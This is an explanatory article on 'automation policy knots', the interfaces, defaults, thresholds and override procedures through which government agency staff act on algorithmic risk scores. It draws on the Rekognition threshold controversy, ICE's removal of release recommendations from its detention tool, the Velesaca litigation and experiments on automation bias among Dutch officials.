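# Automation Policy Knots: How Interfaces, Procedures and Staff Discretion Shape What Government Algorithms Do

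## What is an automation policy knot?

An automation policy knot is the set of interfaces, processes and rules that bind an agency's staff to an automated system and so shape its results. The term comes from the study of how governments use software in decisions about individual people, such as who keeps a benefit, who waits for trial in jail, and which family gets a visit from a social worker. In many of these decisions, the software produces a score or a recommendation, and an official then acts on it, changes it or disregards it. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argued that these interfaces, processes and rules are a form of policy, even though agencies often buy them ready-made with the software.

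### A caseworker, a score and a box

Suppose a caseworker in a typical benefits office opens a claimant's file and sees a risk score of 78 out of 100. A risk score estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case that the claimant has misreported his income. Below the score is a recommendation to suspend payment. She can accept it with one click, but if she disagrees, she has to open a box, type her reasons and send them to her supervisor.

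Somebody chose 70 as the threshold, the score at which a case is flagged and treated differently. Somebody also chose the default, which is what happens if no staff member intervenes. In this office, the suspension takes effect at five o'clock unless the caseworker has stopped it. Stopping it is an override, a staff decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

The system will flag some honest claimants and miss some who have misreported their income. An honest claimant who scores 78 is a false positive, and a claimant who has misreported his income but scores 40 is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more misreporting but also suspends more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. The office can use the data to estimate roughly how many mistakes of each kind to expect at each threshold, but not to decide how many wrongly suspended families are worth one caught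 misreporter.

An agency's written policy is what the law, rules and guidance say it should decide. Suppose the policy lets the agency stop a payment once it has established that the claimant is no longer entitled to it. The applied policy is the pattern of decisions the agency actually makes. In this office, payments stop for people who score above 70 unless a caseworker has the time, and is willing, to write a paragraph to her boss. No legislature voted for that rule, which results from the combination of a threshold, a default and a text box.

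Suppose 150 claimants score above the threshold in each of two offices. In the office just described, staff override 15 of the recommendations, and 135 people lose their payments. The second office runs the same model with the same threshold under the same law, but payments continue until a caseworker has telephoned the claimant and confirmed the suspension. Staff there confirm 75 suspensions, so 60 people keep payments they would have lost in the first office. An audit of the model would not detect this difference. These figures are invented, and how far real officials change their behaviour when an agency changes the default or the form is a fairly hard empirical question.

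The unit of study therefore has to include more than the software. Here, an algorithmic decision system means software that scores, sorts or recommends in individual cases, together with the staff and procedures that act on its output.

### How the term came about

The word "knot" comes from computing research. In 2014 Steven Jackson, Tarleton Gillespie and Sandy Payette published a conference paper called *The Policy Knot* for people who study how groups work and socialise through computers. According to Jones (2015) in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, the three coined the term while reflecting on products such as Google Buzz, a short-lived social network, and Girls Around Me, a phone app that showed users nearby women and information from the women's Facebook accounts. They argued that design and everyday practice affect policy, and that policy affects both in turn.

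Jackson and his co-authors were arguing against the habit of treating policy as the last step, in which engineers build a system, people use it, trouble follows and lawmakers respond. They held that policy can also "precede and prefigure design and practice", a phrase that *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool for labour organisers, quotes from them. Ten years later, Jackson returned to the image of the knot with a larger group in *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a disease. Whether diagnosis improves depends on the software, how the clinical team works and malpractice law. Each changes what the others require, so an engineer can't hold two of them fixed and fit the third to them. The paper describes the three as a knot that loosens, tightens, comes undone and gets tied again.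 It also defines policy to include both written rules and the ways people draw them up and apply them, which is broad enough to cover the gap between a caseworker's rulebook and what she does in practice.

Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of law and technology, turned this description into a recommendation. She observed that lawmakers tend to respond to problems with automation by simply adding a human to the process or removing one, and that this often leaves the value they meant to protect less safe. She blamed the mistaken view that humans and machines are separate parts that a rule can add or remove. She argued for actively balancing policy, design and practice, because rules fail to work as intended when any one of these is developed without regard to the others. Her article used "Automation Policy Knots" as a heading four years before the passage that scholars of government usually take the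 phrase from.

Jones saw a knot as something a good regulator ties. She offered seven principles for tying it, including informed risk assessment, ways to detect and correct errors, and an honest comparison of different ways to divide the work between people and machines. Her scope ran from automated telephone calls to self-driving cars, and public agencies were only part of it.

One of her examples uses chess to illustrate the logic. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, two American amateurs beat a supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. They knew much less chess than the grandmasters but used their computers much better. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was superior to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. Someone who had examined only the players, or only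 the programs, would have picked the wrong winner. The result is now dated because chess programs no longer benefit from human partners.

Mulligan and Bamberger then narrowed the idea to agency staff and machine learning, which is software that infers its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Their article is mainly about procurement and why agencies should treat buying such a system as making policy. They list five places where policy enters a system: what it optimises for, the measurable outcome that stands in for what the agency cares about, the type of model, the training data, and how staff and the system interact. They discuss knots under the last of these, in a couple of pages with two main examples.

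One example is the default confidence threshold in Amazon's Rekognition software, which police departments were using to match faces. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union kept the default of 80%, compared the members of Congress with a database of arrestees and got 28 false matches, about 5% of the legislators. African-American and Latino members were over-represented among them. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% or more for many law enforcement uses. A police department that kept the default had in effect adopted a general-purpose product's setting as its policy on how many innocent people it was willing to misidentify.

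The other example is a legal version of the text box. Some jurisdictions require a judge who departs from a risk score to justify the departure on the record. This takes time, and it may leave the judge open to blame if she releases someone against the recommendation and he then commits a crime. Mulligan and Bamberger expect such rules to feed "a culture of deference to machine reasoning" even where the law might favor human judgment. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure the effect. Judges might instead write the required justification and continue to decide as they did before.

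The two articles use the term differently. For Jones, a knot is what a regulator achieves by doing the job well. For Mulligan and Bamberger, every agency whose staff use a machine learning system already has one, and it may be bad and unintended. Their sense is more useful for studying agencies because it also covers failures.

### Policy at the counter

The idea that officials make policy one case at a time is much older than machine learning. It goes back to the political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* dealt with public employees who meet citizens directly and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. He called them street-level bureaucrats, and welfare workers and police officers are the standard examples. Discretion here means the room an official has to choose among lawful decisions in a case. Lipsky thought it unavoidable. Rules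 are vague or don't cover the situation, and there are more cases than workers have time for, so they develop routines to cope. Those routines, he wrote, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

The distinction between written and applied policy comes from Lipsky's argument that officials at the counter make policy because they have choices. That argument raises the question of what happens when software takes over some of those choices.

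The best-known answer comes from Bovens and Zouridis (2002), whose *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* followed the Dutch student grants office through decades of automation. At first, the office closely matched Lipsky's account of street-level bureaucracy. Officials knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing and judged each case on its circumstances. This personal approach had its benefits, but it also led to serious unfairness. Officials gave a young woman less than a young man on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

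Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the steps before it, so officers had less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for every decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, most of the officers were gone. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

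Bovens and Zouridis call the stage at which officials press buttons and type into forms a screen-level bureaucracy, and the fully automated stage a system-level bureaucracy. They argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn statutes into code and must decide what each vague term will mean for everyone. The student grants system, for example, applied an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule wrongs every applicant, at least until someone sues, rather than only the people served at one counter. But designers don't see individual applicants, so they can't treat one differently because he came by car.

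They limited the claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under detailed legal rules, and left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. Within those limits it has held up fairly well. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and that they decide about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Civil servants decide the remaining cases, but the software selects those cases, using fraud-risk rules or because data is missing, so an official with full discretion over her cases may have no say in which ones she receives.

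Other researchers found that front-line workers in automated offices still had plenty of discretion. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, sorted the literature into a "curtailment thesis", which holds that technology reduces or abolishes front-line discretion, and an "enablement thesis", which holds that it gives front-line workers more resources. Zouridis and colleagues cite research that contradicts their own earlier view, in which inspectors behaved strategically and kept some of their freedom despite tools meant to constrain them. They also cite a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that discretion in automated offices is concealed rather than shifted. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found front-line workers who welcomed the extra information from a digital tool but used the tool only in part, because they preferred to deal with clients in the traditional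 way.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution rather than simply increasing or reducing it. In their account, officials lose discretion over routine tasks but may gain it in complex cases because they have better information and more time, while managers acquire new means of oversight. One of their cases is an early warning system in the regional government of Valencia that looks for irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants there treat the alerts as a starting point and can set them aside. The paper is mainly conceptual, with examples, so "redistribution" is better read as a way of framing the question than as a finding about how much discretion moved and where.

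Some of this disagreement comes from people counting different things. A tax return that a computer settles alone involves no front-line discretion, while a social worker who ignores half the fields on her screen has some. Both can be true in the same ministry in the same year. Jorna and Wagenaar's study raises a harder problem. As Goldsmith and Yang describe it, the monitoring system in that study recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they used. If that is typical, an agency's records may show perfect compliance in an office where staff often improvise, or the reverse.

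Automation policy knots occur mostly in the middle of this history. An office without software has none, and an office that has automated every case has few staff left to be part of one, apart from those who answer the telephone and handle objections. The model case is the Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s, who was formally responsible for decisions and had a button to press. Many officials who work with risk scores today are in roughly the same position.

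### Trusting too much and too little

Researchers have names for the ways an official in this position can go wrong. Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system, either despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. The caseworker shows it if she accepts the score of 78 despite a correct payslip in the file. Algorithm aversion is undue reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, as when she dismisses every score after seeing one bad one. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. An official who does this might override half of the recommendations and appear independent, even though all her overrides go to claimants who remind her of her neighbours.

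The first two definitions depend heavily on the word "undue." A caseworker who accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations may be deferring blindly, or she may have checked them all and found 95 sound. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent assessment of the right answers as well as the acceptance rate. Experimenters can build such an assessment into their tasks, but agencies rarely have one.

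These tendencies matter for law because many safeguards depend on human oversight, a requirement that a person review, approve or be able to change an automated output. The caseworker with her box counts as human oversight, but whether she protects anyone depends on what she can see, how much time she has and what consequences she faces for disagreeing with the output.

### What the idea claims and where it stops

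The central claim is that the same model can yield different policies. If so, testing the model's accuracy or fairness can't establish how an agency treats people, and a change to a form or a default may deserve as much scrutiny as a change in the rules. It seems just as likely, though it gets less attention, that two quite different models can yield much the same policy if staff mostly ignore both.

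In its weak form the claim is close to a truism, since hardly anyone believes that screens and procedures make no difference. It would be more useful to know how much difference they make compared with the model itself and everything else that goes on in an agency, but the concept names a relation without providing a way to measure it. We therefore can't tell whether one agency's knot is tighter than another's. The override rate, the obvious candidate, isn't a suitable measure because a low rate is equally consistent with an excellent model, a frightened staff and an impossible caseload.

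It is also unclear where a knot ends. The text box is surely part of it, but it is less clear whether the caseload, the training course or the supervisor's temper is. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) cover similar ground in more detail. They divide the subject into human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making, and subdivide each. Bureaucratic processes, for instance, include resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies. They used this framework in an eight-month study of a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. It would suit a researcher who wants a checklist for studying an office better than the idea of a knot would.

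The phrase "automation policy knot" is rare, even among people who study how interfaces, procedures and staff discretion shape what government algorithms do. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments and from studies of courts, child protection and benefit agencies, none of which use the phrase. Applying their results to automation policy knots therefore takes some interpretation. That interpretation is safest where the model stayed the same and something around it changed, such as the interface or a procedure.

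## How does a model's score become an agency's decision?

A risk score has no effect on anyone until an office acts on it. Seven steps usually separate a claimant's form from the letter that stops his payments: data entry, score, category, recommendation, staff review, decision and record. Somebody makes a choice at each step, and it is rarely the same person throughout.

### From the form to the file

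Before the caseworker in the benefits office sees the number 78, a clerk or the claimant himself has typed in his income. The agency or its software supplier chose the fields on the form. If the form has a field for monthly income and he works by the day, he has to pick a month or guess an average, and the system then treats his answer as a fact. Somebody also chose what the software does with a blank field. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a similar problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether offenders will commit new crimes. Reviewers for California's prison department objected that its data came largely from what offenders reported about themselves, with no protection against exaggeration.

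A model's designers, who usually work for a vendor, choose what its score predicts. A court would like to know whether someone will commit another crime, but nobody has a full record of crimes, so designers predict rearrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. Designers also choose whether to use one model for everybody. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery shops that served East African Muslims because software had flagged their food stamp payments as possible fraud. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model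 for all shops and separate models for different communities is a policy decision.

Agencies often know little about such choices. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 American states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most didn't even have a record of the problem the model was supposed to solve.

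The score may then be converted into a category, so that the caseworker sees "high risk" instead of 78. Someone has to decide where "high" begins and sometimes which group a person is compared with. COMPAS lets an agency choose among eight reference groups, which the vendor defined by sex and by setting, such as jail or probation. The same answers could produce a score that is high compared with women on probation but unremarkable compared with men in prison. An agency may not notice that it has this choice. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin, which used COMPAS in sentencing, had ever deliberated about how the tool used gender. Labels can also mislead. If 20% of the claimants in the top band have misreported their income, the office is also applying the "high risk" label to the 80% who have not.

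A recommendation attaches an action to the category. The office could attach either suspension or a telephone call to a score of 78, because the score itself implies neither. Senior managers usually choose the action, sometimes with lawyers or under a statute. Many American courts use a matrix that combines scores into advice about release before trial, and some child protection agencies require an investigation above a certain score.

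Then a member of staff reviews the case and chooses whether to agree with the score. Managers decide which cases reach her, how many she gets in a day and what she must do to disagree, which in some offices includes writing down her reasons. The decision is a legal act, and the law usually determines which official may make it. But whoever configures the software often decides what happens if that official does nothing, and a supervisor may be able to reverse her decision.

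Last, the system stores a record, with fields chosen by the vendor or the IT department. To find out what staff contribute beyond the model, an analyst needs both the recommendation and the final decision for every case, including those the model did not flag. She also needs to know which cases called for action, which is much harder to learn because agencies seldom investigate people they have decided to leave alone.

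### The arithmetic of staff review

The part of this path that runs from the flag to the decision reduces to a short formula. Let F be the share of cases that the model flags, c the rate at which staff clear flags, and a the rate at which they add cases that the model did not flag. Then:

**share of cases acted on = F × (1 − c) + (1 − F) × a**

In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 need action. The model flags 2,000 cases, and 700 of those need action. It therefore wrongly flags 1,300 cases and misses 300 that need action.

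Under procedure A, staff review every case. They clear 40% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. They also flag 20% of the missed cases and 2% of the other unflagged cases. Under procedure B, clearing a flag requires written reasons, and unflagged cases close automatically. Staff clear only 10% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones, and add no flags.

| Type of case | Number | Acted on under A | Acted on under B |
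|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, needs action | 700 | 630 | 686 |
| Flagged, does not need action | 1,300 | 780 | 1,170 |
| Unflagged, needs action | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Unflagged, does not need action | 7,700 | 154 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,624** | **1,856** |

With the same model and threshold, the agency acts on 1,624 cases under procedure A (690 rightly and 934 wrongly) and 1,856 under procedure B (686 rightly and 1,170 wrongly). In the formula, F is 0.2 under both procedures, but the clearing rate c falls from 29.5% under A to 7.2% under B, and the adding rate a falls from about 2.7% to zero.

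Procedure B makes two changes that have opposite effects on the number of cases acted on. Requiring written reasons sends 446 more flagged cases through to action, 390 of them wrongly. Automatic closure removes the 214 cases that staff used to add, 154 of which were mistakes. Together, the changes give 236 more people a wrong decision, but an agency that counted only correct actions would see almost no difference, because those fall by just four.

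Suppose the agency keeps procedure B and asks the vendor to bring wrong actions back down to 934 by improving the model. Because staff clear only a tenth of wrong flags, the vendor would have to cut those flags by a fifth, from 1,300 to about 1,040, without losing any of the right ones. That may be possible, but it is a large improvement to require just to offset the effect of a text box and an automatic closure.

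The formula combines the rates put into it and does not predict how staff will behave, so the large effect in the example comes from those rates. The rates may also change when the agency changes something else. If it lowers the threshold and doubles the number of flags, staff with the same working hours may well check each one less carefully. The total can also hide who is affected. Sixty of the correct actions under procedure A concern cases that the model missed, and procedure B takes none of those 60 actions. The people concerned may be glad of that if the action is stopping a payment, but if it is a visit to a child in danger, these omissions are perhaps the worst failures in the table.

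### Ten levels, and the step between five and six

Engineers have long had a vocabulary for dividing a decision between a person and a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and acts without help from the computer.
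2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if he asks.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
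10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For a public agency, the step from the fifth level to the sixth is probably the most important, because at the sixth the system acts on a case that nobody gets round to, whereas at the fifth the case stays as it is. A person can stop the action at both levels, so an official could truthfully tell a court in either situation that a human has the final say.

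Suppose staff review a share r of the flagged cases in time and agree with the recommendation in a share p of those. If action requires approval, the agency acts on r × p of the flags. If action requires only the absence of a veto, it also acts on the cases staff did not review in time, a share of 1 − r. The gap between the two rules is therefore 1 − r, regardless of the model's accuracy or the staff's judgment. For example, if staff review 1,500 of 2,000 flags and agree with 900, the agency acts on 900 cases under the approval rule and 1,400 under the veto rule. If they review all 2,000, the two rules give the same result.

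A hiring freeze therefore means that fewer people lose their payments where staff must approve each suspension, but more do where suspensions take effect unless staff veto them. The benefits office whose suspensions take effect at five o'clock operates at the sixth level, and the office that waits for a telephone call operates at the fifth. Requiring approval isn't always better for claimants, though, because a backlog of emergency grants awaiting approval leaves people without money.

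One office can operate at several levels of the scale at once. Under procedure B, an unflagged case closes without human review, which puts it at the seventh level or above, while staff can still stop action on a flagged case. The scale also doesn't account for how difficult a veto is. An official who can refuse with one click and one who must write a memo and defend it to her supervisor may both work at the sixth level, but they are unlikely to refuse equally often.

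### The threshold in Amazon's face search

A default setting can also affect the outcome well before anyone makes a decision, as the 80% threshold in Amazon's Rekognition did when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested it on members of Congress in 2018. According to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the database held 25,000 arrest photographs and the test cost $12.33. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

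Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only the pairs that score above a threshold. Amazon said the ACLU had used the wrong threshold in its test. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported a spokesman's statement that 80% was fine for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company guided police towards at least 95%. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, said the threshold should be 99%. He added that Amazon had rerun the test at 99% against a collection of faces 30 times larger and found no false matches.

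If that is right, the threshold looks more important, because the same product produced 28 false matches at one setting and none at another. The size of the database, which the police department chooses, also matters. As a rough calculation, if every comparison is independent, a search that wrongly matches 5% of people against 25,000 photographs would wrongly match about 40% of them against 250,000.

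Amazon says in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* that customers choose the threshold, and that 80% may be enough for something like a personal photo collection. But if a customer doesn't choose a threshold, Amazon sets it. The ACLU of Northern California complained that Amazon made no effort to ask users what they wanted the software for and gave all of them the same default. In its current instructions for programmers, AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, Amazon still lists the threshold as optional, with a default of 80%.

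*About-Face*, by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a system that Amazon worked on with police in Washington County, Oregon. The system had no threshold and displayed the five closest faces however low their scores were, so an officer who searched for a man who was not in the database would still see five candidates. The news came out two days after Amazon had repeated that police looking for suspects should use a 99% threshold. An Amazon manager then defended the department on the ground that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven".

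That defence shifts responsibility from the threshold to the staff review. It may be a good defence, but that depends on how often officers reject all five faces they are shown. Amazon later returned to recommending a 99% threshold, and in June 2020 it suspended police use of the software for a year. It denied that the FBI's use broke this moratorium, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*.

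### The recommendation that ICE removed

The ACLU's test involved no real suspects, so it can't show what officials do when a setting changes. A change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) comes closer to showing this. ICE arrests people whom the government may deport. The law lets officers detain or release many of them while their cases are pending, and officers must consider flight risk and danger to the public. Since 2012 or 2013, officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment, which grades both risks and recommends what to do.

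The tool could originally recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond, referral to a supervisor, or detention without bond. According to the plaintiffs' account in Judge Alvin Hellerstein's ruling in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (better known as *Velesaca v. Decker*), ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. That left detention as the only outcome the tool could recommend, although it could still refer a case to a supervisor. An ICE spokesman confirmed to Vice, in *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, that the release option was gone but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond. Evans and Koulish (2020), who were the first to publish how the algorithm worked, argued in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences had driven it all along and that it tied detention to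 enforcement policy instead of risk.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), the political scientist David Hausman measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing cases shortly before it with cases shortly after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The people ICE arrested in the first days of June 2017 were presumably much like those it arrested a week later, so the change probably caused any sudden jump in the results on the day it took effect. Hausman found that the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

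Officers did not make up for the missing recommendation. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers' override rate rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

Officers' overrides before the change help explain the result. Officers had rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but had almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. The formula's clearing rate for detention was therefore near zero, and the number of people in detention followed the number of detention recommendations almost one for one. Hausman knew of no other setting in which officials practically never overrode a tool's advice to detain. He suggests that ICE officers, unlike judges, lack independence from their superiors.

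This makes it hard to say whether the officers trusted the software. They may have deferred to it because they thought it assessed risk well, or they may equally have taken the missing option as a sign of what management wanted. A caseworker whose boss keeps reversing her releases could stop ordering them without believing in the algorithm. The person stays detained either way, and Hausman's data can't separate the two explanations.

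A second limit is that the same update changed how the tool scored flight risk and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the missing recommendation. The study is good evidence that the software changes together roughly halved releases, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Some early coverage also overstated the tool's effect. *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a complaint by the New York branch of the ACLU, quotes a news report that detentions of people with no criminal history tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. But ICE was also arresting more such people, so detentions would probably have risen under the old software too.

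### *Velesaca v. Decker*

The records behind Hausman's study were first used in a lawsuit. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained them from ICE under the Freedom of Information Act. As Hausman explained in a declaration for NYCLU (2020), they included the tool's risk grade, its initial recommendation and the final decision for each person. From January 2013 until 5 June 2017, ICE's New York office released 2,227 of 13,532 people, about 16%, and set a bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released 109 of nearly 6,800 people, under 2%, and set a bond for four.

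People the tool graded as low in both flight risk and danger fared little better. The office detained 53% of them without bond before the change and more than 96% (310 of 322) afterwards. So the software could still grade people as low risk, but that grade had almost stopped affecting the decision.

New York's figures fell much further than the national figures, which Hausman found had halved. The two aren't directly comparable, because the New York figures are averages over several years and his estimate measures the drop at the moment of the change. Even so, the software is unlikely to explain the whole fall in New York. The plaintiffs alleged that the office had also adopted an unwritten rule against release at about the same time, and they challenged this "No-Release Policy" in February 2020.

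ICE replied that no such policy existed. Its lawyers argued that the final decision lay "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel", who considered each person individually after using the tool. They pointed out that officers were departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending criminal charges.

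Hellerstein was not persuaded. A high share of arrests with criminal charges could explain a sudden fall in releases only if that share had jumped in about 2017, and ICE did not claim that it had. More departures from the tool did not explain why refusals had risen so sharply. The agency, he wrote, "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, although nobody had produced a memo setting it out. On 31 March 2020 he barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

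The order covered practices in general and did not tell ICE to restore the old software. In December 2020, NYCLU went back to court and told the judge that ICE was still using the modified tool. An ICE witness had testified that the agency had not changed any substantive policy or practice, or identified any that it needed to change. The parties settled in 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the settlement requires officers to consider release in every covered case, document their assessment of each person and undergo training, and it gives the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data.

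Because of those data, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court in March 2025 to enforce the settlement. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the New York office released one person and offered bond to none, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the plaintiffs' figures in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of those months fell under President Biden, so the orders of the administration that changed the tool can't be the whole explanation. Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, as Newsday reported. He ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

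## Do officials defer to algorithms more than they should?

Hausman's data could not show whether ICE officers trusted the software or were wary of their supervisors. Experiments are better suited to that question because the experimenter chooses what advice people see and often knows whether it is right. The experiments so far give little support to the common worry that officials accept whatever a computer recommends. People in them accepted some advice they could have recognised as wrong, but the same groups often rejected advice that would have helped them.

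### Pilots and their instruments

The study of automation bias began in aviation, when aircraft were getting computers that monitored the instruments and told the crew what to do. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, reports a simulated flight task in which some participants had such a computer and others watched the gauges unaided. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better at monitoring.

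The participants with the computer made two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person does what the system recommends even though other evidence shows that it is wrong. An official in the benefits office would make an error of omission by overlooking an obvious discrepancy because the score is low, and an error of commission by accepting the score despite a correct payslip.

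Psychologists have proposed two main causes. The first is that people use the machine's answer to save themselves the mental effort of looking for information. Mosier and her colleagues described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A caseworker who does this never opens the payslip. The second is that people believe the machine's judgment is better than their own, so the caseworker reads the payslip but decides that the computer must have detected something she missed. Giving her more time might help with the first problem but would probably do little for the second.

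People may rely too much on automation because it performs well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense, since someone who has seen 500 correct alerts has little reason to check the next one.

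All this work predates machine learning in government, and its findings may not apply there. The flight simulator had gauges that showed the true state of the aircraft, so a participant who looked could see that the computer was wrong. A caseworker cannot check whether a claimant will misreport his income next year. She may also never find out that she made a mistake, whereas a pilot often finds out quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

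### Three Dutch experiments about teachers

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran one of the first direct tests of automation bias in a government setting, in three experiments on teacher evaluation in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines because they are machines, participants should follow the prediction more often when told it came from an algorithm.

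Two experiments, with 605 and 904 citizens, produced no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the teacher being assessed. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from a person, so the algorithm does not seem to have caused the prejudice, but it did not remove it.

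The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either.

Null results like these rule out large effects better than small ones. As a rough guide, if 605 people are split evenly between two kinds of advice and make a yes-or-no choice, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about eight percentage points. With 1,345 people, it is about five. Studies of this size could therefore have missed a three-point gap, which would amount to 30,000 people across a million benefit decisions. The finding that stereotypes mattered equally for both kinds of advice is even less certain, because it compares one difference with another, which roughly doubles the margin of error.

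Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants behaved differently because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. The third experiment took place shortly after the scandal, which they think had made officials more alert to discrimination and to bias in algorithms. This is plausible, but the design can't test it, because between the second and third experiments the participants changed from citizens to officials and the scandal became a national issue. Civil servants might have shown no selective adherence even before the scandal, because of their training or because they answer a survey on ethnicity more carefully than other people.

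In May 2021, a few months after the government had resigned over the scandal, Dutch police officers in another experiment rated their trust in a piece of police software at about five on a scale from one to seven. This is indirect evidence that the scandal had not made Dutch officials suspicious of algorithms in general, since the rating would probably have been lower if it had. The scandal may still have made them careful about ethnicity specifically, which the police experiment did not vary. Running the teacher task with officials in a country that had no such scandal would be a better test.

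Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward reported in 2022 that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than ordinary people. So the Dutch results, in which people treated algorithms and experts alike, don't hold in every setting.

### Where to send the police car

For the police experiment in *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch officers to help close off the area around a crime. Each officer saw up to three cases (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), which gave 294 responses. A map showed two places where the officer could go, and a mock AI system recommended one based on the suspects' likely escape route. The Dutch police were developing a real system of this kind.

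The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favor. For example, cash machine robbers usually leave by motorway in a fast car, so officers would want to be near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either that place or the other one, and half of the recommendations came with a short explanation.

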